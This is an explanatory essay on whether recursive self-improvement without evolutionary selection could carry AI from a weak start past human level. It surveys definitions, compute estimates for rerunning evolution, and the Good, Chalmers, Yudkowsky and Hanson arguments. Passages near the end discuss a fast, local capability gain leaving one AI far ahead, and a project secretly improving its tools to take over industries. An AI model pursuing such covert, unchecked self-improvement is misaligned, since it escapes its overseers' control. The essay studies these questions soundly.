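# Non-evolutionary recursive self-improvement: whether it can reach and pass human-level intelligence, and what evidence could settle it

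## What the question asks

In recursive self-improvement, a system improves itself and thereby gets better at making the next improvement. I. J. Good, a British statistician, argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Researchers have disagreed ever since about whether the process could start, how far it would run and what would stop it.

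Natural evolution took life from simple organisms to human intelligence without a designer, by producing variants blindly and letting the more successful ones leave more descendants. Whether any other process could do the same is an open question. A system might instead improve itself by learning, reasoning or doing research on itself, starting far below human ability and eventually passing it. How plausible this seems depends on what counts as self-improvement, what counts as evolution, and which stage of that improvement one means.

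### Self-improvement and recursion

A system improves itself when its own activity makes it, or its successor, better at some task. This requires a judge, meaning whatever determines what counts as "better", such as the rules of a game, a proof checker, a test suite, another model or a person. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, includes the judge in its definition of self-improvement and traces the field's typical failures to it.

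In November 2026, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine colleagues gave a language model access to its own 27 billion weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), some graded answers to maths problems, and a programming workspace with the training tools switched off. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the model withdrew its edit in five of eight sessions, but its best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 problems it had never seen. This is self-improvement, but it isn't recursive, because every session began from the original weights, so the model that scored 63.8% never edited its own weights. Even if it had, being better at maths problems might not have made it better at editing weights.

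Recursion requires exactly that link. The useful quantity is recursive gain: how much better an improved system is than its predecessor at making the next improvement, given equal resources. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, makes this precise. Let *w*ₜ be the least work that system *t* needs to produce a successor better than itself by some fixed amount, with a fixed allowance of information from outside. The next system shows recursive gain if

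*w*ₜ₊₁ < *w*ₜ

or if, for the same work, it can make a bigger improvement than its predecessor could. The predecessor must also have helped to produce it. And the yardstick moves: each improvement counts relative to the system that made it, since a fixed target score can get easier to reach without improvement itself getting any easier.

In Sunehag's small worked example, a program has to find binary words in an unordered catalogue. As it searches, it splits the entries into those with a 0 and those with a 1 in the first place, then splits again on the second place, and so on. It keeps both groups, and the one it didn't need this time shortens the next search. Each round lets the program find two more words within a fixed amount of work, and takes less work than the round before. If the first split of a round is undone, the next round takes just as much work as that one did, so the saving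 comes from what the program built. This meets the definition of recursive self-improvement, but it is obviously not a route to superintelligence.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a paper on robots, proposes a similar check for messier systems. Researchers would withhold what the improver learned from earlier repairs and see whether its next revision of itself is worse.

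Recursive gain can also run out. If work comes in whole steps, each reduction saves at least one step, so a loop that starts at *w*₀ steps can have at most *w*₀ − 1 reductions for improvements of the same size. A longer run needs bigger improvements or different information. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives the example of an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs faster, applied to its own source code. The first pass might speed it up by 20% and the second by 3%, and a few passes later there is nothing left to gain, because the faster compiler only applies the same optimisations sooner. A plateau is the point at which further rounds stop producing gains.

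People use the term "recursive self-improvement" in different ways. Yampolskiy reserves it for systems that escape diminishing returns altogether. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* both use it to mean full automation, in which AI develops its successor without human involvement. Richard Socher, who runs a start-up called Recursive, told an audience in Lisbon that people confuse recursive self-improvement with automated research, according to Xataka's *Richard Socher, CEO de Recursive y experto automejora recursiva*. A fully automated laboratory might still find each improvement harder to make than the last, and improvements might get easier in a laboratory full of people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the loop can run through people, AI agents, automated tests and computers together, without any single program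 rewriting itself.

The question, then, is how much the loop makes for itself and how much it gets from outside, whether as human data, a stronger teacher, new computing power or human choice of goals. Yampolskiy sensibly distinguishes acquiring more of the kind of memory a system already has, which uses resources, from engineering a faster kind, which is self-improvement.

### What counts as evolutionary

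The geneticist Richard Lewontin set out the standard conditions for natural selection in 1970: individuals differ, the differences affect survival and reproduction, and offspring resemble their parents in the traits that matter. By analogy, self-improvement in machines is evolutionary if there is a population of variants, variation arises with little or no foresight, and measured success determines which variants leave descendants. Non-evolutionary self-improvement relies instead on directed improvement, in which the system uses feedback, reasoning or proof to work out what to change and makes the change in a single line of systems.

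The parts are separable, which is where the trouble starts. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, takes up an old illustration, a combination lock with 23 lettered wheels. Guessing whole phrases at random, one per second, would take about 10²⁵ years to hit the right one. If each wheel stays put once it is correct, the job takes about ten minutes. In general, for *L* wheels with *b* letters each, random search takes *b*ᴸ tries on average, and the step-by-step kind needs at most about *L* × *b*. There is only one lock, and nobody copies it. So blind variation plus memory can find very unlikely things with no population at all, a process Arthur calls cumulative selection, of which natural selection is one special case. (The lock does need a helpful judge. If it only ever reported "open" or "shut", nobody would know which wheels to leave alone, and the wait would go back to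 10²⁵ years.)

Now take gradient training, the method behind nearly all modern AI. The rule is

*s* → *s* − *η*∇*L*

where *s* is the network's weights, *L* measures its error, ∇*L* points in the direction in which the error grows fastest, and *η* is a small step size. There is one set of weights and a computed direction, so it fails the test on both population and blindness. Arthur still counts it as cumulative selection, because the random choice of training examples makes the steps noisy and because weights near a good setting change more slowly than weights far from one, but doesn't call it natural selection. Other writers go further. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) treats the habit of tying evolution to gradient-free methods as an accident of one computing tradition. *Towards a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning* (2021) lists gradient descent and genetic algorithms side by side as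 forms of selection, and calls selection the only efficient way to solve complex problems with many variables.

Calling gradient training a form of selection has some mathematical basis, since a population under selection does tend to climb towards higher fitness. But selection works by trying variants and losing most of them, while gradient training calculates which direction is uphill. If both count as selection, learning without evolution is impossible by definition, and no evidence could bear on the question. It is more useful to call a process evolutionary only if it improves by trying and discarding variants.

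Self-play in a board game is also a fairly clear non-evolutionary case, because gradient training improves a single line of systems. A program such as Google DeepMind's AlphaZero plays against itself and trains on the games. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as distilling the products of one generation into the next while the underlying design stays fixed. The case would become borderline if a designer kept a pool of rival players and let only the winners seed the next round.

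A model trained on its own best answers is harder to classify. The model writes many answers to each problem, with some randomness, a judge keeps the ones that pass, and the model trains on those. The answers form a population with variation and selection, but they don't reproduce. Only a single model persists, and gradient training changes it. The variation also isn't blind, because each answer draws on everything the model has learned. "Directed improvement with a selection step inside it" is probably the fairest label, though someone who thinks selection was the main cause of improvement in nature can reasonably say that it contributes here too.

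A system that keeps an archive of competing agents, by contrast, is better classed as evolutionary. An agent is a language model inside a scaffold, the ordinary program that gives it tools, memory and instructions. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine as a system that lets agents modify themselves, tests the results and keeps a diverse archive, so that promising changes can continue along several branches. It clearly has a population and selection. Its mutations are unusually well informed, because a language model proposes changes with some idea of what might help, but the process is still evolutionary. Animal breeders also steer variation, and Arthur points out that selective breeding still meets Lewontin's conditions.

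The remaining case is AI engineers improving the next model, which looks like directed improvement inside a laboratory but like selection among many directed efforts across the industry. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) includes scientific theories among the things that evolve, because they vary, publications and teaching preserve them, and the more accurate ones win out. Ideas about training AI fit that description. Still, an engineer who changes a training recipe usually has a reason, and the change goes into one next model.

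### Three stretches of the climb

A weak start is a system far below human ability, especially at designing systems like itself. A human-level system can do what skilled people do across nearly all intellectual work, including AI research. This is a higher bar than some authors set; Genewein and colleagues, for example, use median human performance. A self-improvement loop would have to get from a weak start to human level, keep improving as it passed through that level, and continue beyond it. Success at one stage may be weak evidence of success at the others, because different things are scarce at each stage.

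People can give a system far below human level examples, correct answers and competent judges, but the system has no skill at design. Yampolskiy quotes John von Neumann as saying that machines that build machines only degenerate below a critical size, and that above it the process can become explosive. Yampolskiy also reports the view that the self-improvement loop needs greater-than-human ability to start, a "Catch 22". If there is such a threshold, a weak program's failure to improve itself is poor evidence about a strong one. A strong system's success at improving itself also doesn't show whether a weak one could have reached the same level alone.

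Around human level, people and machines do the research together, and speed becomes a misleading measure of recursive improvement. Sunehag describes a case in which AI agents take over coding and experiments, so each improvement takes less human effort but more machine computation. If human effort was the limit, improvements arrive sooner even though each comparable one now takes more total work. A laboratory can therefore speed up with no recursive gain. Self-sustaining acceleration is a much stricter standard, which requires AI progress to speed up with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside input.

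Beyond human level, the main obstacle may be evaluation rather than skill. Genewein and colleagues say that measuring general intelligence in that range with any finite benchmark is an unsolved problem, and they suspect that self-improvement loops could stall without good enough evaluation. They also observe that millions or billions of fast copies of a human-level system might amount to superintelligence, even if no single copy were more intelligent than a person. That would pass human level by adding computers, which are an outside input, so it would not show whether recursive self-improvement can do the same.

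### How present systems reached their level

Human engineers designed today's leading systems and trained them by gradient descent, mostly on human writing. According to Genewein and colleagues, a large network first learns to predict human-generated data, then goes through rounds of fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. Over the past year, these later rounds, which often use synthetic tasks, have begun to use as much computing power as the initial training, or more.

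The same authors roughly estimate the growth behind this. Each year, computing power per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency (how little training computation it takes to reach a given level of ability) about threefold. Together these multiply to about elevenfold growth a year. Measured in orders of magnitude, a little over half of that growth comes from more and cheaper hardware, which is nearly all outside input. The rest came largely from many small changes, and for most of the decade it was people who found them.

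Anthropic says that humans once drove every step of AI development and that it now delegates a growing share of the work to its own models. AI systems already outperform most people at some tasks. Sunehag discusses one example: in September 2026, some 10,000 OpenAI agents proved that the equations of fluid flow, with a smooth external force, can break down in finite time. But where AI has risen from a weak start to human level, it has relied on human designs, human data and bought computing power, not on a self-contained loop.

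As of December 2026, AI does part of the work of improving AI. The AI Security Institute reports that AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and that in some projects they propose and test their own ideas, while people still set the priorities and judge the results. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, attributes much of a recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI but finds that AI cannot yet make very large contributions to the key stages of training entirely by itself. Anthropic says we do not yet have AI that designs and develops its own successor.

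### Four answers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, expects the loop to pass human-level intelligence on its own, with each gain leading to larger ones. In a line quoted on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, he says such a process "should either flatline or blow up", because steady progress would require diminishing returns at an improbably exact rate.

A more cautious answer is that the loop works only above some threshold of ability. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) links that threshold to introspection and looks for the formal capacity a system needs for its improvements to compound rather than degenerate.

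Sakana AI, a Japanese company with a laboratory devoted to recursive self-improvement, is betting that the process needs selection and diversity. The company models its work on biological evolution and builds open-ended systems that improve collectively.

Chen and colleagues think the loop slows or stops for lack of outside input. They read the evidence as showing that open-ended self-improvement is limited in every way anyone can currently measure: it needs grounding in something external, it tends to collapse when a system learns from its own output, and it needs computing power.

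## What natural evolution shows

Evolution produced human minds from animals with a few dozen nerve cells, and every step arose through blind variation. So there is at least one route to human intelligence that requires no foresight. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects achieved long before people did.

The philosopher David Chalmers argues that because evolution produced human intelligence, people can probably build human-level AI before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, find two claims in this argument. One is that the problem can't be extremely hard if a blind process solved it. The other is that engineers could run an evolutionary search themselves, given fast enough computers. Neither is quite what the case for non-evolutionary self-improvement needs. Shulman and Bostrom note that the evolutionary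 record doesn't show that selection is the only way to get intelligence, or the easiest. But it also doesn't show that another process could follow the same route. A single line of systems might get stuck where a population would lose some members and continue through the rest.

Evolution also had enormous outside input. The Sun supplied the energy, and the physical world provided a fully detailed test of each organism, which the search did not have to build or run. Since nothing in the record is more intelligent than people, evolution is an existence proof only for reaching human-level intelligence.

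### The cost of rerunning evolution

Shulman and Bostrom count neurons to estimate the computing power needed to simulate the evolution of intelligence. They start with the first nervous systems, less than a billion years ago, because engineers with electric power don't need to reinvent cell chemistry. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has 10⁵ neurons, roughly as many as a fruit fly, the total is 10²⁴, which they multiply by ten to include all other animals. Simulating one neuron takes anywhere from a few arithmetic operations per second to about 10¹⁰, depending on the detail. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would then take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. (Their own inputs seem to put the lower end nearer 10³⁴.) The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10¹⁶, and they concluded that even another century of Moore's law would not close the gap.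 Bostrom reached much the same conclusion in *Superintelligence* (2014).

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used the cost of evolution as one of several yardsticks for how much computation it might take to train "transformative" AI. The calculation takes the average ancestor to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does about 10⁴ operations per second. With 10²¹ such animals alive at a time, over 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is

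10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ operations.

Cotra gave only about a 10% chance that the methods of 2020 would need more than this. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt checked the figure by a different method, starting from the solar energy that reaches the Earth. If living things turned all of it into computation as efficiently as a human body does, the total would be at most 2 × 10⁴⁰, or 6 × 10⁴⁰ at the efficiency of a brain. Both totals are close to the original figure, given how rough the estimates are.

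The largest training run that Epoch AI, a research institute, has on record is that of xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. For 2026, a commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* works out up to 1.3 × 10²⁷ for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, from the probable number of chips and three months of training, and *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* uses the same figure. So

10⁴¹ ÷ (5 × 10²⁶) = 2 × 10¹⁴

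10⁴¹ ÷ (1.3 × 10²⁷) ≈ 8 × 10¹³

and the biggest run of 2026 is too small by a factor of about 80 trillion. At Cotra's rate of 10²⁵ operations per second, it amounts to roughly two minutes of evolution. Frontier training runs have grown about fivefold a year, which would close the gap in some twenty years, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) argues that such growth can't last unless AI transforms the economy. The same article puts the world's AI chips at the equivalent of 20 million Nvidia H100s. Running flat out on nothing else, they would need around 80 billion years.

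These totals may still be too low, because they cover nervous systems but not the environment the animals lived in. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* raises this objection to Cotra, and one reply is that very long runs of fairly simple games might replace that environment. Shulman and Bostrom are also inclined to think that an artificial environment built to reward reasoning would work better than a copy of nature, though nobody has shown this.

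Training with about as much computation as evolution used in two minutes has produced models that converse, write programs and prove theorems. For some purposes, gradient training evidently needs far less computation than selection. But those models learned from human writing, itself a product of evolution and culture, so the comparison is weak evidence about how a system would improve from a weak start. Cotra gives the example of AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Its training took about 10²³ operations, less than a second of evolution, which by that comparison should have produced something like an early jellyfish. But AlphaStar also learned from human games.

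### How much a cleverer search could save

Natural selection is an inefficient way to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of it acts on other traits, such as immune defenses against parasites that keep evolving. Mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring. Bigger brains use more energy and slow down growth, so selection often works against them. Removing these inefficiencies could improve efficiency by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and Shulman and Bostrom say they can't tell which.

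Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, tried to break down the saving in a 2014 comment on *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*. He started from a requirement of 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ operations per second for a year, and estimated that $500 billion worth of computers would fall 10 to 20 orders of magnitude short. Gradient methods might save about ten orders of magnitude. A carefully designed test might measure a person's fitness in an hour instead of a lifetime, saving about five more. Better mutation rates, better-chosen mutations and some use of past scores might add a few.

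If "a few" means three, these reductions together bring Cotra's 10⁴¹ down to 10²³, the size of the AlphaStar run. So either some of the reductions aren't real or computing power stopped being the obstacle years ago. The first seems more likely. An hour-long test is far shorter than a human life, but most of Cotra's total comes from worms, which live for only weeks, so the test would reduce the total by much less. The test also doesn't exist. Another commenter asks what series of problems would let general intelligence win out over specialised tricks, which is again the problem of the judge. Christiano wasn't confident either. He gave the project somewhat more than a 1% chance of already being feasible, if someone had a clean theory of evolution to work from.

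The faster tests and better mutations would only speed up a search that still works by selection. The non-evolutionary case rests on the gradient.

### A fitness score compared with a gradient

Suppose a system has *d* adjustable numbers and a score *R*. Nudge all the numbers at random, by a small amount *σ* times a random vector *ε*, and the score changes by about

Δ*R* ≈ *σ* (*g* · *ε*)

where *g* is the gradient, a list of *d* slopes, one for each number. Each trial therefore gives one equation in *d* unknowns, and it takes about *d* trials to find all the slopes. Picking a winner extracts even less, since the choice of the best among 30 variants carries at most log₂ 30, or about five bits. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, works backwards from the error and finds all *d* slopes for the price of a few trials. With seven billion parameters, that is a few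 trials against seven billion. Christiano's ten orders of magnitude would fit a saving of this kind for the human genome, which has about three billion letters.

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, work out what this means for evolution strategies, a family of methods that get by without backpropagation. The version they study makes *N* randomly altered copies of a model, scores each one, and moves the original by the average of the alterations, weighted by score. The ratio of useless sideways movement to movement along the gradient is

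√((*d* − 1) / *N*)

A model with seven billion parameters and 30 copies moves about 15,000 units sideways for every unit in the useful direction. Reducing that ratio to one would take about seven billion copies.

Despite those numbers, the method works. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used it with 30 copies to tune language models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Earlier work had needed 10,000 copies or more for far smaller networks. A three-billion-parameter model went from 10% to 60.5% accuracy, while the best reinforcement learning run reached 32.5%. Dailey and colleagues found that for long stretches of training, all 30 copies scored worse than the original, yet the original kept improving. Some copies scored worse than others, and those differences still provided information about which changes would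 improve the original.

Gradients can therefore save at most a factor of *d*, and in these models the sideways movement must be mostly harmless. This may depend on the language models' earlier gradient training, which could have left them at a point with many good directions nearby. Dailey and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained a small image classifier from random weights, but with 60,000 parameters and 16 copies the ratio is only about 60. The language model improved less when they followed the single best copy instead of the weighted average, so some of the method's success comes from estimating a gradient rather than from selecting the best copy.

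A more serious limit on the gradient's advantage is that calculating a gradient requires a score that changes smoothly as the parameters change. A network's weights usually allow that, but a genome and a program's source code don't. A system that rewrites its own code therefore can't calculate which changes would improve its score. It has to reason about a change or test it, and testing changes and keeping the ones that work is selection again. The advantage of ten orders of magnitude therefore applies to learning within a design. It doesn't obviously apply to finding a better design, which recursive self-improvement would also need at some point.

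A search method that needs less computation than evolution may not get as far. Cotra allows that there could be astronomically many dead ends for every good solution, and that gradient methods might always end up in a dead end. Shulman and Bostrom point out that natural selection also gets stuck, in places that an engineer would notice and avoid.

### Observer selection

All of this assumes that evolution's success is evidence of how hard the problem was, which it may not be. Shulman and Bostrom compare the possibility that intelligence evolves on most planets that have life with the possibility that it takes so much luck that only one living planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ever produces it. In either case, everyone who can ask the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so we would see that evolution had succeeded however unlikely success was.

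How much this matters depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, we should favour hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. This multiplies the odds that intelligence evolves easily rather than with difficulty by about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and the objection mostly disappears. Shulman and Bostrom admit that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as though we were drawn at random from all observers. The fact that we evolved then doesn't help us tell which hypothesis is true, so we need evidence that our existence didn't guarantee.

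Traits that evolved more than once are evidence of how easily intelligence evolves. Our existence required intelligence to appear in our own ancestors, but not in octopuses. The last ancestor we share with them was a wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses have since developed large brains, memory and tool use. Intelligence also evolved in crows, which split from our line about 300 million years ago, and in elephants, which split about 100 million years ago. A crow named Betty, with no training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. It seems that clever animals can evolve from ones with simple nervous systems without an extremely unlikely event.

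The gap between clever animals and people is harder to judge, because human-level intelligence has appeared only once. Slides by Shulman list three possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, there is a hard step between crows and humans, or their shared ancestor happened to have a brain design that was unusually easy to extend. The absence of a second human-level species is only weak evidence for a hard step, because the first such species may well prevent any others, and people did drive the other hominids to extinction.

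Timing puts a rough limit on how much luck the evolution of intelligence could have involved. The physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson model it as a series of *n* hard steps, each of which would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them by time *t* then grows as *t*ⁿ. The Earth has used about 4.4 billion of its roughly 5.5 billion habitable years, so among the planets that succeed at all, the share that do so this early is 0.8ⁿ. That is 21% for seven steps, and about two in ten billion for a hundred. Our past could therefore include a few hard steps, but not hundreds, and the model makes it very unlikely that more than one came after our ancestors split from the chimpanzees' six million years ago. Carter also took our late arrival in the Earth's habitable life as evidence that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve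 than a planet stays habitable.

The objection doesn't undermine the existence proof, but it weakens the step from "evolution did it" to "so it can't be that hard". It also matters which evolutionary steps were lucky. If the luck was in the origin of life or of complex cells, engineers can ignore it, because they don't have to repeat those steps. If it was in the first neurons, today's artificial ones might be missing something important, though the abilities of current networks make that harder to believe than it was in 2012.

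### Learning and culture

Human abilities come from individual development as well as from selection among genes. Every child goes from helplessness to adult competence without anyone selecting among rival versions of the child. Cotra puts the computation in a human brain from birth to the age of 32 at about 10²⁴ operations, several hundred times less than the Grok 4 run. But a newborn isn't a weak starting point in the relevant sense, because its genome, about 750 megabytes of information, already specifies how to grow a brain that learns very quickly.

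Culture is a better parallel, because each generation starts from what the last one worked out. Human abilities have grown greatly in the last hundred thousand years with little change in the brain. Before farming there were fewer than ten million people, and now there are over eight billion, with writing, mathematics and laboratories. Shulman and Bostrom cite work suggesting that human genetic adaptation has sped up recently, but the ten thousand years since farming began are only about 400 generations, far too few for new genes to account for this growth in abilities and population. Some of the growth was recursive, because writing and mathematics made it easier to invent other things, including better mathematics.

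On one reading, this is directed improvement. People notice a problem, think about it, change something for a reason and teach others the result, which they couldn't pass on through their genes. If that is mostly what happened, nature contains an example of enormous improvement to which natural selection contributed little.

On the other reading, culture is itself a selection process whose variants are practices and ideas. People in the Amazon made poisonous manioc safe to eat by soaking, grating and cooking it, long before anyone knew the poison was cyanide. Presumably many groups tried many recipes, and the ones that worked spread. Both readings are partly right, and history can't separate them, because no culture has ever improved without many people trying different things. Experiments that remove selection from an otherwise unchanged loop test this more directly.

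In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) draw opposite lessons from this history. Hanson argues that tools help improve other tools, but in bursts that usually end quickly. He counts at most three bursts that had a large and lasting effect on world growth. In his view, good tools need thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of makers and users. His example is Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose skilled team built computer tools in the 1960s in order to build better ones. The team's ideas spread widely, but it never gained a large lead over others.

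Yudkowsky emphasizes brains and thinks even farming sets too low a standard for comparison. He thinks the important factor was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own resources or structure, and that this helps to explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. On Hanson's account, a single system improving itself would lack the large community that made culture work, whereas Yudkowsky thinks it could redesign the brain that does the inventing, which no culture has managed. Engelbart's failure does little to settle the disagreement, since his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and its tools didn't change their users' brains.

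## Arguments that self-improvement must take off or run out

No culture has redesigned the brains that do its inventing, so history can't show what would happen if something did. Several writers have tried to work out the answer by argument instead. They start from similar premises but reach opposite conclusions, mostly because they disagree about how much each improvement helps with the next.

The shortest argument is in Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. People managed to design this machine, and it is a better designer than they are, so it should be able to design something better than itself. The next machine could do the same, and so on.

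But if no better machine is possible, a better designer might only produce the same machine faster or more cheaply. The argument also doesn't apply to improvement from a weak start, because it begins with a machine far above human level.

### Chalmers's premises

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) splits the argument into premises so that critics must say which one they reject. The premises are that people will build human-level AI, that greater-than-human AI will follow soon after, and that this will lead to superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument assumes that nothing, such as a war or a decision not to continue, stops the systems from using their abilities.

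The step from human level to just above it relies on an extendible method. Chalmers calls a way of making intelligent systems extendible if it can easily be improved to make more intelligent ones. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible. Copying a brain into a computer isn't either, since a more accurate copy is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer, and the past decade supports Chalmers on this point. But longer training takes more computing power and usually more data, which come from outside the system, so people can extend a method without any system improving itself.

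The step to superintelligence relies on the proportionality thesis. If one system is more intelligent than another by some proportion, the best system it can design must also be more intelligent by at least that proportion. Suppose that designers with ability *A*₀ build a system with ability *A*₁ = (1 + *g*)*A*₀, and let *D*(*A*) be the ability of the best system that a designer with ability *A* can make. Then

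*D*(*A*₁) ≥ (1 + *g*) *D*(*A*₀) ≥ (1 + *g*) *A*₁

so the new system can improve on itself by at least as large a proportion as its makers improved on themselves. After *n* rounds, ability is at least (1 + *g*)ⁿ times the starting level. With gains of 10%, it doubles within eight rounds and passes a hundred times the starting level in 49. Chalmers doesn't need this to hold for every kind of system, or forever. One family of designs that keeps it up for a hundred rounds or so would be enough.

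If the proportion falls, the result can be completely different. Suppose a 10% gain makes possible only a 5% gain, which makes possible only 2.5%, and so on. The total is

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21

This loop keeps finding improvements forever but never gets more than about 21% above where it started. Growth has a limit whenever the percentage gains add up to a finite total, which here is 20%. If the gains shrink more slowly, such as 10% divided by the round number, neither their sum nor the growth has a limit.

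| Gain in each round | After 3 rounds | After 49 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, … | 1.33 times the start | 107 times | No limit |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … | 1.19 times | 1.55 times | No limit, but the first doubling takes about 620 rounds |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, … | 1.18 times | 1.21 times | Stops at 1.21 times |

Diminishing returns therefore don't necessarily impose a ceiling, but they can slow a loop so much that it plateaus for practical purposes, as when it needs 620 rounds to double and about six billion to improve tenfold.

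Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he still finds proportionality plausible because small differences in people's design ability seem to produce large differences in what they design. Turing could design a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. The example is weak support because it compares two people facing the same problem. In a self-improvement loop, the problem gets harder each round once the easy improvements are used up, and the example doesn't show whether ability rises faster than difficulty.

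Design ability could also take off while other abilities don't. Chalmers restates the argument in terms of any ability that helps create systems with more of the same ability, without mentioning intelligence. Programming may be one such ability. But even if each program wrote a successor that was better at programming, the programs would reach human level across nearly all intellectual work only if their other skills improved too. Chalmers calls it an open question whether that would happen.

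### Scales and rounds

"Ten per cent more intelligent" has no agreed meaning. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale of intelligence, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of chess ratings, which measure the odds of winning on a logarithmic scale. If a program's rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a given opponent rise exponentially.

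The choice of scale matters less for whether gains run out, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm. It matters more when one of the scales has a maximum. As a system's accuracy approached 100%, its average time between mistakes could grow without limit, yet the system might still be unable to do anything harder.

Steady gains amount to an explosion only if the rounds are short. The 49 rounds that take a system to a hundred times its starting level would last about 25 years at six months each, and less than a year at a week each. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described how progress would accelerate if AI took over the work of making computers faster. Each doubling of computer speed would also double the speed of the AI doing the work. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely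 many doublings would fit into four years.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that a loop with separate rounds can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds shorten fast enough that their total length is finite, as Solomonoff's do. If rounds have a minimum length, no gain per round is large enough to make up for it. Training a model or making a chip always takes some time, so this kind of explosion is very unlikely. But growth could still be exponential or faster until it approached some ceiling, and if that ceiling were far above human level, the difference might not matter much to anyone living through it.

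### Yudkowsky's case

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats thought as something a system can invest in getting more computers, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which produce more thought. The outcome depends on the return on that investment. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago in 1942, where each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 more. If the average had been slightly below one, the reaction would have died away. At 1.0006 it doubled every two minutes, and it was that slow only because some of the neutrons arrived late. If all of them had arrived promptly, the same multiplication would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second.

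A self-improvement loop with poor returns would stall. If output grows only as the natural logarithm of work, a million units of work yields about 13.8 units of output, and reinvesting those adds only about 0.00001 more. Yudkowsky doubts that intelligence works this way, because human evolution didn't need exponentially more time for each comparable gain. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits that this is a huge simplification. He also notes that cleverer ancestors may have faced stronger selection for intelligence, which would partly explain why the pace held up.

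His main argument is that an AI could redesign the mind that does the inventing, by spending its gains on more hardware, faster processing or better basic learning algorithms. In an exchange with Hanson over *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky describes this as replacing *y* = *F*(*t*), where a fixed process makes progress *y* over time *t*, with

d*y*/d*t* = *F*(*y*)

so that the rate of progress depends on the progress already made. This doesn't guarantee an explosion. If *F* is flat or bounded, the loop can be stuck for a billion years, which is his explanation for why self-optimising compilers stall. He expects most AIs not to take off.

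Yudkowsky expects self-improvement to either stall or explode, and gives progress at anything like a human scale an extremely low chance, according to a summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*. But growth between these extremes is mathematically possible. If the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of current ability, for example, ability grows as the square of time. The exponent doesn't need fine tuning, since other powers between zero and one also give steady growth of this kind. Yudkowsky has a better case about speed, because nothing obvious would hold a loop running inside computers to the pace of human research.

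### Hanson's reply

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's full claim, which is that we are likely to see a "fast, local increase in capability", over weeks or hours, that leaves one AI far ahead of everything else. Hanson mostly disputes that the increase would be local. In their 2008 debate, he imagined a company called UberTool that plans to use its tools to improve its tools, in secret, until it can take over most industries. An investor would want very good reasons to believe this plan could work, and Hanson thinks we should want equally good reasons from anyone who makes the same claim about an AI project.

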